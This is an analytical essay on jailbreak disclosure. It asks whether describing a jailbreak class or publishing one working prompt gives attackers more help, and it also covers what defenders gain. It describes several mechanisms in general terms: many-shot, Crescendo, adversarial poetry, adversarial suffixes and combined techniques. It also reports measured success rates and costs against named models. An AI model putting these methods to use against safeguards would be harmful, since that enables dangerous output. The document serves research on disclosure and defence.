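# Describing a jailbreak class or publishing one working prompt: which is more hazardous, and how much detail to write up

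## What a jailbreak class is, and how much detail a write-up can give

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that makes it produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have many uses, and a model that can find a security hole for a program's owner can also find it for a thief. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests and add filters, and other people, from hobbyists to professional testers, look for ways past both.

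Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards has to decide how much to write about it. The write-up can include a prompt ready to paste into a chat window, explain the trick in general terms without a prompt, or fall somewhere in between. Most people would first guess that publishing the prompt is more dangerous. An argument for the opposite view starts from the fact that developers can block a prompt, but nobody can recall an idea once it is published. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what the safeguards consist of, what makes a group of jailbreaks a class, and what a write-up can contain besides a bare idea or a finished prompt.

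### What a jailbreak has to get past

Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but the model has also learned to be helpful and follow instructions. In *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks from November 2026, Kumari attributes their success to the conflict between these two aims. A jailbreak puts a forbidden request into a form that the model treats as an ordinary instruction. Training cannot cover every form a request might take, so some jailbreaks succeed.

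Safety classifiers are separate AI models that check what the user sends and what the model writes back, and block what looks harmful. Getting the model to cooperate doesn't switch them off. The AI developer Anthropic made this point to SecurityWeek after a researcher announced a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5, adding that coaxing a model to continue after it has refused is an old and well-known trick. The distinction is sound, even though Anthropic was defending its product, because a prompt that gets past the model's training may have got past only one layer of protection. Kumari reports that in an Anthropic test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

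*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets past the classifier for some requests in that margin, narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole range of them. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking.

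Monitoring happens after the conversation, so it can catch a prompt that got past training and classifiers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, explains that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and relies on monitoring to detect successful attacks and shut them down. Developers can also restrict who has access to a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to partners it trusts. None of these layers stops every attack, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model resist every jailbreak. It aims instead to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to find.

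All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public, users can run their own copies without a classifier or an account that the developer could close. The developer also cannot update copies already downloaded.

### What it means to block one prompt

"Blocking" a reported prompt can mean several things. A developer can filter for its exact text, which stops only people who copy it unchanged. It can also add the prompt and some variations to a classifier's training data. The classifier should then stop similar prompts too, but only testing will show how similar they have to be. The most ambitious measure is a class-level fix, a change to the model or its classifiers that stops both the reported prompt and new ones of the same kind.

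Anthropic attempted a fix of this broader sort in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic then trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report and states that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99 per cent figure is the company's own and concerns the technique as Amazon described it, so it does not measure how well the classifier blocks loosely related techniques.

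Jailbreaks also succeed or fail by degree, more than attacks on ordinary software do. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next try or after a small change. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, that users of a hosted model cannot easily tell which version they are using, and that a problem can no longer be reproduced after it is repaired. A "blocked" prompt is therefore usually one that, as far as the developer can tell, now rarely works on the current version.

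### Jailbreaks that share a mechanism

A jailbreak class is a family of jailbreaks that work by the same mechanism. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the model's context (the text it processes before answering) with invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually over many turns. Kumari explains both methods to general newspaper readers without naming the many-shot method or printing a prompt for either.

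Jailbreaks in the same class share a mechanism, even if their wording and topics differ. Two Crescendo conversations, for example, may have no sentence in common, and one may drift towards malware while the other drifts towards fraud. A class description explains the mechanism without giving a prompt to copy. Conversion means turning that description into a working prompt, and how hazardous a class description is depends greatly on how hard conversion is and for whom.

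Jailbreak classes can be broad or narrow. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an AI benchmarking consortium, sorts attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, based on how they get round a model's safety controls. It files each attack under its dominant mechanism, which suggests that some attacks use more than one. It covers only attacks that fit into a single message, so it excludes Crescendo. A sentence that names one of the four families and a page that describes one of the seventeen mechanisms would both count as class descriptions, but the page leaves the reader much less to work out.

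MLCommons published the taxonomy of jailbreak classes but keeps the set of attacks secret, partly so that developers do not tune their models to the test and partly for responsible disclosure. In effect, it treated the classes as safe to publish and the individual attacks as unsafe. This is only weak evidence that the classes are safe, because the benchmark uses only attacks from existing work, and naming the mechanism of a technique that is already public gives away little.

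### Seven levels of detail

A write-up can give different levels of detail, from saying only that a model has a weakness to reprinting the model's answer to a dangerous question. The table below lists these levels from most general to most specific. "Skill" means skill at prompting language models, not knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or hacking. Anthropic's July 2026 draft scale for grading jailbreaks also separates these two kinds of expertise.

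| What the text gives | Usable without skill? | Serves any request? | Survives the blocking of one instance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | No | There is nothing to use yet | Yes, as a reason to keep searching |
| The class | No, the reader has to convert it | In principle | Yes, until a class-level fix |
| Why it works | No, but conversion takes less guesswork | In principle, and it suggests variants | Yes, and possibly some class-level fixes too |
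| A template | Yes | Yes, within the domain where it works | In part: the fixed wording is easy to recognise |
| Code that produces prompts | Nearly: someone has to run it | Yes, if it accepts any request | Yes, if its prompts differ enough |
| One working prompt | Yes | No, unless the jailbreak is universal | No, or only after rewording |
| The harmful output itself | Yes, without any model | No | Yes, no block can recall it |

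Readers who see an announcement that a weakness exists learn that searching for it would be worthwhile, even if the announcement includes no prompt they can use. If it names the model and the domain, they also know where to look. Naming the jailbreak class narrows the search further.

An explanation of why the class works shows readers what the safeguards fail to detect, so they can predict which features of a prompt matter. After a fix, they can also use it to look for another way to cause the same failure. Of the items in the table that are useful only with a model, the explanation probably stays useful longest.

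A template is a working jailbreak prompt with a gap for any harmful request. Its author has already turned the technique into a prompt, so someone who knows nothing about language models can use it. However, the wording around the gap stays the same, so a classifier can learn to recognize it. Code that generates prompts can avoid this weakness by varying the wording on each run, so blocking one prompt doesn't block the others. Running the code takes a little technical ability but no skill at jailbreaking.

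A reader can use a working prompt as is, but it gets an answer to only one question. Once the developer has blocked it, little risk remains except that rewording may make it work again. This holds only if the prompt works for just that question. If the jailbreak is universal and a reader can swap one harmful request for another, the single example in the write-up is effectively a template.

The harmful output belongs at the end of the table for a different reason. A researcher who reprints a model's weapon instructions to prove that a jailbreak works has published those instructions, and readers can use them without the jailbreak or the model. How bad this is depends on the content and on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would rate as severe, assuming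 no other tool could find it then. One that leads a model to the same flaw today rates zero, since every scanner detects it. What else is available changes less for weapons, and careful researchers treat such output as too sensitive even for private reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recounts that Barton-Cooper redacted the evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon when he reported a universal jailbreak to the developer xAI in October 2025.

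The choice between describing a class and publishing a prompt is therefore too narrow, because it leaves out templates and code. A class description has wide reach but takes skill to use, while a single prompt takes no skill but has hardly any reach. Templates and code have wide reach and take no skill. A paper can describe a class in careful general terms and still link to a repository with the program that generated the test prompts. In that case, the program is a greater hazard than any detail in the description.

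Two draft rating scales from 2026 measure some of the same properties. Anthropic scores a jailbreak's breadth and, separately, the effort needed to turn the technique into a running attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, grades similar properties from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a zero for ease of deployment on the Forum's scale means that a knowledgeable person has to steer the jailbreak, and a three means that a novice can use it with little effort. Anthropic's draft does not score durability separately, and it mentions the lack of a near-term mitigation only as a reason to raise a score.

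However, both scales rate the jailbreak, and a researcher about to publish needs a rating for the text. Anthropic scores the effort an attacker needs after obtaining what it calls the "recipe". A template is plainly a recipe, but Anthropic does not say whether a class description is one. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's score includes the effort of turning a description into a working prompt, and the comparison between class and prompt depends on that effort.

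### Idea hazards and data hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines terms that apply to this problem. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard is such a risk posed by specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is one posed by a general idea, "even without a data-rich detailed specification". His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer" needs, because such a developer can work out the details.

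A working prompt sits on the data side of this distinction and a class description on the idea side. Templates and code are data too, but data that keep the reach of the idea behind them. (Bostrom also has a "template hazard", which concerns bad role models and has nothing to do with prompts.)

The fission example shows that an idea can be a serious hazard without any data, but not that ideas are worse than data. Bostrom catalogues hazards without ranking the two, and he leaves open how common or serious each one is. The hazard from an idea depends largely on how many people are "suitably prepared" to use it. Building a fission bomb took a national industrial programme, so the idea alone was useless to almost everyone who heard it. A jailbreak may take only some practice and a subscription, which would make the idea useful to far more people. Experiments are needed to find out how much preparation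 a jailbreak takes.

Bostrom's third relevant category, the attention hazard, applies to the top row of the table. An adversary has many possible ways of doing harm, and pointing out a promising one shortens the search even if the information was already public. Concealing an idea can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the idea is valuable. A researcher who announces that a model is broken and conspicuously refuses to say more therefore still creates some risk.

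### The compromise that software security reached

People were arguing about whether to publish security flaws long before computers existed. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* begins in 1853, with a treatise on locks whose author held that open discussion of their weaknesses "must lead to public advantage". In software, the dispute was between researchers who found flaws and the vendors responsible for them. An early settlement was called responsible disclosure. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the finder told the vendor when the information would come out, and the vendor had to adapt. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has collected reports of flaws since 1988, arranged fixes among the affected vendors and then helped publish advisories, came to find the word "responsible" too vague and too likely to turn a technical problem into a dispute about good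 and bad conduct. It prefers coordinated disclosure, in which finder and vendor negotiate the date, sometimes through a third party, and the public learns of the flaw after a fix or an agreed period. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this "a hard-won compromise". Governments have since written it into law. Cattell and colleagues cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires software manufacturers to adopt such a process.

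The bargain works because a fix normally arrives. After that, the details are less useful to attackers, and users have a reason to want them. A fix is less certain in machine learning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an early assessment that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partially, and are considerably expensive or considerably reduce performance.

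Software security also distinguishes between classes and instances. Since 1999, a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures has catalogued individual flaws in specific products. A companion list from the mid-2000s, Common Weakness Enumeration, catalogues the types of weakness behind them, and Cattell and colleagues credit it with giving defenders a shared language for root causes. The field publishes these classes openly but withholds new flaws until vendors have fixed them, which suggests that the classes are not the greater hazard.

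The parallel is limited. An attacker who knows a type of software weakness can look for it in a very large number of different programs, and each instance has its own patch. Jailbreak classes apply to a small number of rather similar models, and there may be no clean patch for any of them.

### The claim as premises

The argument that a class description is the more hazardous publication can now take a definite form.

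1. A developer can block one working prompt, after which the prompt is worth little to anyone.
2. A class description enables its readers to write new prompts, which the block on the old one does not stop.
3. Therefore describing the class transfers more capability to misuse than publishing the prompt does.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false. The argument holds only if the developer blocks the prompt before many people have used it, and if readers of the description didn't already know the class and can turn the description into a working prompt more easily than they could find a jailbreak some other way. A less obvious assumption is that the published prompt reveals nothing about its class. A reader skilled enough to convert a description may well be able to work out from the prompt how the class works, and would then have both the class description and a tested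 example.

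## How much each level of detail helps an attacker

Anyone can use a working prompt until the developer blocks it. A description of the jailbreak class stays useful for longer, but only to readers who can write a working prompt from it. Calling the description more hazardous assumes that those readers would do more harm with it than everyone would do with the prompt before it stops working.

People who break models professionally seem to accept both premises of the argument, that old prompts stop working and that the ideas behind them remain useful. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of model safeguards, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected jailbreak techniques from academic papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers. They seldom used a prompt as they found it, because they expected developers to have patched the ones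 that circulate widely. Instead they built new attacks from the same mechanisms, and they describe public sources as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". They present this view as an expectation that guided their work, not as a result, so it counts as informed opinion.

### A prompt also shows its class

The way FAR.AI's team worked also supports the main objection to the claim. The team sometimes started from a described method and sometimes from a published prompt. They learned mechanisms from the published prompts, and blocking a prompt doesn't prevent this, because anyone can still read it after it stops working.

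A reader who can learn the mechanism from a prompt in this way will almost always find the prompt at least as useful as a description. The claim therefore depends on there being readers who can turn a description into a prompt but cannot infer the class from a prompt. Both tasks require much the same familiarity with language models, so probably few readers fit that description when the prompt is in ordinary language.

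Readers can't always tell a prompt's class from its text, though. Some prompts end with an adversarial suffix, which DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) describes as a mathematically calculated piece of text. A reader can copy the suffix but learns almost nothing from it about how to make another. Prompts that mix several techniques are also hard to learn from. Timm and colleagues note that jailbreaks are usually mixtures, and when they measured the effect of each technique, some made no difference and some made the attack less effective. A reader would need a lot of testing to find out which part of a long mixed prompt makes it work, and a description that names the decisive technique makes that testing unnecessary.

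Readers can also have a language model do the generalising, so they don't need the skill to do it themselves. A study of jailbreaks written in verse comes close to testing this.

### A class that is easy to use once named

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that many models will answer a harmful request if it is written as a poem. They named the class and tested it on 25 models from nine companies, but withheld the poems and published only a harmless imitation. According to Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*, the team told Wired that the verse was "too dangerous to share with the public" and that the method is probably easier than one might think.

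Those two statements are in tension. If the method is easy, withholding the poems gives little protection, because the name of the class already tells an attacker most of what they need. According to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, other jailbreaks need technical skill, but anyone who can write a few stanzas can use this one. The stanzas don't have to be good, either. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, told DW that no specialist author had worked on the prompts and that perhaps the team were "terrible poets".

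The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, and on average the models gave unsafe answers to 62 per cent of them. They then took 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons test set and had a language model turn each one into verse in a single pass. The requests succeeded 8 per cent of the time in plain prose and 43 per cent of the time in verse. An unskilled person with access to a cooperative model could presumably do something similar, and a developer who blocked only the 20 original poems would not have stopped that person.

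The 43 per cent success rate was measured on prompts converted by a model that had written instructions about the form and five of the withheld poems as examples of style. It therefore doesn't show how often someone with only the description would succeed. The result supports the objection at least as well as the claim, because a handful of working prompts and a short instruction were enough to produce more than a thousand new ones. Bisconti and colleagues do not report a conversion without the examples, which would be the most useful result for a researcher deciding what to withhold.

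The advantage of handmade poems over automatic ones varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 handmade poems and 67 per cent of the automatic ones, so automatic conversion kept most of the effect against that model. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 35 per cent of the handmade poems and 5 per cent of the automatic ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 45 and 10 per cent. The two sets contained different requests, and the handmade set was small, so the gap may be partly an accident of the sample. Still, it suggests that a carefully made prompt keeps an advantage over a mass-produced one when the model resists the class fairly well. If so, withholding the handmade poems did some good after all, mainly for the models that were harder to break.

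Newer flagship models have replaced the ones in the study, so its percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. Its ranking, with handmade verse first, automatically generated verse second and prose last, will probably stay accurate for longer.

### A class that takes weeks to rebuild

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI companies, published a very different class of jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of attacks that succeed against some of the best safeguards in use. The researchers told the two affected companies at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced the attack in collaboration with the Institute. The researchers left significant details out of the public paper and released no attack texts or code.

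Then they checked whether the omissions worked, which the poetry team, for one, does not report doing. They watched experienced research engineers try to implement the attack from the public paper, and concluded that a successful attack on a real system would take substantial further research and development. The UK AI Security Institute's accompanying post, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the Institute's help.

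The paper reports the check in a single sentence, without saying how many engineers took part, how long they worked, how far they got or whether they had AI coding assistants. The last omission is the most serious, because a capable assistant could supply the engineering that the authors were counting on attackers to lack. The Institute was also judging its own redactions, in a paper it wanted to publish.

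The engineers worked from a text that no longer included the details most useful to an attacker. Their difficulties are good evidence that researchers can describe a jailbreak class and still leave even specialists with a lot to do. But they don't show how hard the work would be with a full explanation, when it could plausibly have taken days instead of weeks.

The poems and the Institute's attack are both classes that their discoverers described without publishing a usable prompt. An attacker can turn the first description into a working prompt in a few minutes by writing a poem, which need not be good, but the second takes weeks of expert work. A general ranking of descriptions against prompts has to average over that range, so it is of little use to a researcher with one particular finding.

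However, a description has to be converted into a working attack only once. After one capable person has turned it into a template or a program, everyone else can use the result without understanding it. This is a realistic possibility, since people share and improve jailbreaks on the forums and chat servers where FAR.AI's team gathered techniques. It is perhaps the best argument for the claim, because it requires only one skilled reader who shares the result. But people who have spent weeks on an attack may prefer to keep it quiet, if only because developers block what circulates. The same skilled reader could also have started from a published prompt, which novices could have used in the meantime.

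### What public knowledge is worth against current models

FAR.AI's leaderboard is the largest recent measurement of what an attacker can make from techniques that are already public. Timm and colleagues broke jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, nearly all from public sources, which fit together in more than a hundred million ways. In June and July 2026 they tried 1,500 of these combinations on each model. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500.

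The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Each combination had to pass two short rounds before the team tested it on the full set of 72 requests in a domain. The team called it a universal jailbreak only if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of those 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
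|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The totals are probably too low, because the automatic graders missed nearly a quarter of the successes that human graders found in a validation sample. The graders also did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so a "success" here means a specific and cooperative answer that may be wrong.

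About 6 per cent of the random combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2 and 46 per cent. Both searches used the same 67 blocks, so the difference comes from knowing which to choose and how to combine them. Timm and colleagues found that the expert relied on a few effective techniques and mostly got further with weaknesses that the random search had also found. Advice about which techniques work on which model would fit in a few lines, and it might give a beginner much of the expert's advantage. A researcher could easily include such advice in a class description without noticing that it is the part most useful to an attacker. FAR.AI redacted some information about successful jailbreaks from its public report, and offers the full version on request to governments, developers and established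 security researchers.

The dollar figures all assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, the program that assembles the combinations and runs them. That attacker holds code, which is two steps further down the scale of detail than an explanation of why a class works. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), stresses that some of the winning combinations used material a person could find with about fifteen minutes of searching, and that the price of breaking Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyber requests alone. But a reader who found only descriptions in those fifteen minutes would still have to build the program or try combinations by hand. Timm and colleagues treat the figures as a way to rank models, not as absolute prices.

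The leaderboard also does not measure how much one new class description helps an attacker. Nearly every technique in it was public before the test began, every attempt went through the toolkit, and there was no comparison group of attackers who lacked the descriptions. A direct test would randomly assign volunteers to receive nothing, a class description or a working prompt, then count how many harmful requests each group gets answered before and after the developer blocks the prompt. Neither FAR.AI nor the Institute ran such a test.

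The leaderboard does show that the value of the same public knowledge depends heavily on the target. It produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks against two of the four models and none against the other two in 1,500 attempts. Those two may still be vulnerable, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which it considers particularly effective against the most robust targets. But when the familiar classes fail, an attacker needs one that nobody has seen before. If a familiar class already works for $58 and some patience, one more description changes little. One more prompt also changes little, at least for people who can already carry out the attack.

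A working prompt saves an expert the time it takes to find a jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), lead author on the Institute's paper, put that time at about ten minutes for many kinds of harmful content and five hours for biological misuse, and reported that for some models it had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A working prompt helps someone who would never have found a jailbreak on their own even more.

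### What happened when people published software flaws

Software security has much longer records of what follows publication than jailbreak research does. Its public catalogue describes each flaw in a few sentences, and sometimes someone also publishes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The description is roughly comparable to an explanation of a jailbreak, and the exploit to a working prompt.

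Most descriptions never lead to a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, about 4 per cent. The median delay before an exploit appeared was two days, although a minority of very late ones raised the average to 91. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found exploits on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, for 2.5 per cent of catalogued flaws, with a delay that gets shorter every year.

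These figures cover the availability of exploits, but attacks are also uncommon. Duo reported research by the security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, which found that attackers had exploited 473 of the more than 17,000 flaws catalogued in 2019. So publishing a description of a software flaw is usually harmless. The comparison slightly understates the risk of describing a jailbreak, because most catalogued flaws are in programs that few criminals care about, while a way past a leading AI model's safeguards is likely to interest somebody.

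Publishing a flaw can greatly increase attacks even if some attackers already know about it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites work by Bilge and Dumitras on 18 flaws that attackers had been using for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, when many more people knew about the flaws, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. In such cases a description, a patch and exploit code can all come out within days of each other, so we can't tell from the increase which of them contributed most to it.

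Forecasters treat exploit code as a warning sign. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within a year of its disclosure. A later version, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), draws on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts and predicts attacks over the next 30 days. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), the system uses signs of exploit code as one input and updates its scores daily, partly so that new code can change them. Exploit code is therefore useful for predicting attacks, but this doesn't prove that it causes them, since people tend to write exploits for the flaws that attackers would want anyway.

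Whether defenders have a patch when the code comes out may matter more than the code itself. The Cyentia Institute's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v7* compared how fast organisations repair flaws with how fast attacks spread, and found that defenders were ahead most of the time if the patch came before the exploit. When the exploit came first, attackers gained a head start of 47 days, though Bellis, in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap*, calls this case rare. Bellis was an executive at Kenna, which sold tools for deciding what to patch, so he had some interest in making the number sound dramatic. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it carries over to jailbreaks. Publishing a working prompt before the developer has blocked it resembles releasing an exploit before the patch, while waiting a month may make it more like releasing one afterwards.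 Delay makes less difference for a class description, because a fix for a whole class may be slow or only partial.

The best evidence that a description can replace a working exploit comes from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known flaws. The agent exploited 87 per cent of them when it was given their catalogue descriptions, compared with 7 per cent when it wasn't. An attacker who already has a reliable exploit only has to run it, so in this experiment a few sentences of description were almost as useful to the agent as finished code would have been.

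That experiment is now dated, and later results are less clear-cut. On *CVE-Bench* (2025), a set of real flaws in web applications, agents running mainly on GPT-4o exploited up to 13 per cent of the flaws without descriptions and up to 25 per cent with them, so the descriptions only about doubled the success rate. A description points an agent to the flaw, which helps most when the remaining work is easy.

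Researchers have kept trying to automate that remaining work. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents cooperating agents that turn catalogue entries into exploits that are shown to run. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that work that once took expertise, access to source code and days of computing now takes one instruction in plain language. The survey relies partly on the same 87 per cent figure, so it is not independent confirmation. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and current models are unlikely to be worse at turning a description into an exploit.

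The comparison with jailbreaks fails in two ways. First, a catalogue entry describes one flaw in one product, so its nearest equivalent is a write-up of one jailbreak against one named model with the prompt left out. A description of a jailbreak class leaves the attacker more to do. Second, feedback is easier to get in software. An agent can run a hundred broken exploits against its own copy of a program unnoticed, while each failed attempt on a hosted model may set off a classifier or draw attention to the account. Attackers who target an open-weight model avoid this risk because they can practise on their own machine.

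### Which attackers gain more from the class

An attacker with no skill and no AI help nearly always gains more from a working prompt than from a description of its class, and far more if the prompt is universal. The exceptions are classes like the poems, where knowing the name is almost enough to carry out the attack. Once the developer has blocked the prompt, it doesn't help this attacker unless a small change of wording makes it work again. The description usually doesn't help them either, unless someone else turns it into a working prompt and shares it.

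With AI help, even a novice can turn the description of a jailbreak class into a working prompt. How much the AI helps depends on the class. The poems needed one pass by a language model, but nobody has reported whether an AI assistant would have shortened the weeks that the Institute's attack took. The assistant may also refuse. Proprietary models often declined when Timm and colleagues asked them to rate harmful requests for a test set, and the team used open-weight models instead. Attackers can do the same, so refusals delay this kind of help more than they prevent it.

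A skilled jailbreaker gains little from either publication when the target is poorly defended, because they could break it in ten minutes anyway. Against a well-defended model, a description of a new jailbreak class could save them hours, and a readable prompt could save more because it is already known to work. The description is more useful to them only if the prompt doesn't show how it works or covers a single narrow request, or if the description explains the failure well enough to suggest variants that the prompt would not.

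The claim is strongest for a team with money, expertise and time. Such a team can spend weeks engineering a method that works for many requests and keeps working after any one prompt is blocked. A single opaque prompt would have given it very little to build on. Teams like this are also the readers most likely to have found the class themselves. Davies and colleagues say they published partly because they thought sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring similar approaches.

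Describing a jailbreak class can be more hazardous than publishing one working prompt when the class is new, the target withstands familiar classes, the developer blocks the prompt quickly, and the prompt reveals little about how to write another. At least one reader must also be able to turn the description into a working prompt, alone or with an AI model, and be willing to use or share it. Better AI help makes it easier both to write a prompt from a description and to work out a class from a single prompt, so it raises the hazard of both publications and may well narrow the difference between them.

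## How much each level of detail helps a defender

An AI model that can turn one jailbreak prompt into hundreds for an attacker can do the same for a developer, who can then train a classifier on those prompts. A published jailbreak therefore helps both sides, so a researcher comparing a class description with a working prompt has to consider what each lets a defender fix as well as what it lets an attacker do.

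### What a developer can do with a report

A developer who receives a working prompt can start by running it, which helps because jailbreaks are often hard to reproduce. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google's review of its rewards for people who report flaws in its AI products, mentions well-written reports with screen recordings that staff still could not reproduce. They could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the model gave that answer only once in a hundred tries. A class description without a prompt would make this harder, because the developer would have to write a working prompt first.

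Blocking the prompt's exact text is quick but easy to evade. For a better fix, the developer has a language model write many variations of the prompt for different harmful requests, mixes them with ordinary user messages, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Without the ordinary messages, the classifier could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

Several prompts from the same class are more useful than one because they show which features the prompts share and which are particular to one author's wording. The developer can also train a classifier on most of them and use the rest to test whether it catches prompts it wasn't trained on. An explanation of why the class works helps with prompts that nobody has reported yet, because the developer can use it to generate variants that attackers haven't tried. It may also show what to change in the model's own training.

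Retraining the model is the slowest repair. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as the basic defence: developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train the model on them. But retraining a leading model is expensive. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety training of models in use is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, and that developers can update a separate classifier much more often. According to *JPU* (2026), most defences inside the model are also static, so attackers who adapt can still get past them. Filters, however, often slow the model down and block some harmless requests.

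### One example of each class

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of how much a developer can do with very few examples. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, was pessimistic about existing defences, some of which people had publicly broken within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each class soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a defence against every possible jailbreak.

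The researchers took six known strategies, including Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking, and prepared an ordinary and an altered version of each. They gave the defences successful examples of the ordinary versions only. The altered versions simulated attackers modifying a jailbreak to get round a block. The training and test sets contained different harmful requests, so a defence could not succeed by memorising topics. For each strategy, a language model then made 1,000 attempts to write new prompts in the style of the examples, which the researchers called proliferation.

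The team compared five defences that used this material:

- rules, written by a language model, that match suspicious patterns of text
- an existing input classifier, retrained on the examples and their variants
- a simpler classifier that works on numerical representations of prompts
- the existing input classifier without retraining, but with the five most similar known attacks shown to it alongside each new message
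- a short protective text added to the user's message before the model reads it

The results for each defence are averages across GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of the ordinary attacks by 99.6 per cent and of the altered attacks by 93.6 per cent. The text-matching rules also did well against the ordinary attacks but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones, as one would expect from a filter that depends on wording. The retrained classifier blocked hardly any more harmless messages than before, but this makes it look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless messages in the test came from the same collection as those in its training.

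When the classifier trained on only the bare examples, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time across both versions. With the full set of generated variants, the success rate fell to about 1.3 per cent. Generating more variants helped more than using a more capable model to write them.

Before writing each variant, the language model summarised the strategy behind the example, in effect working out a class description from a single prompt without a researcher's explanation. Many of its prompts failed to reproduce the strategy faithfully. An explanation from the discoverer would probably help most in those cases, but Peng and colleagues did not compare defenders with and without one. Nobody has measured how much a description adds to the prompt, for either defenders or attackers.

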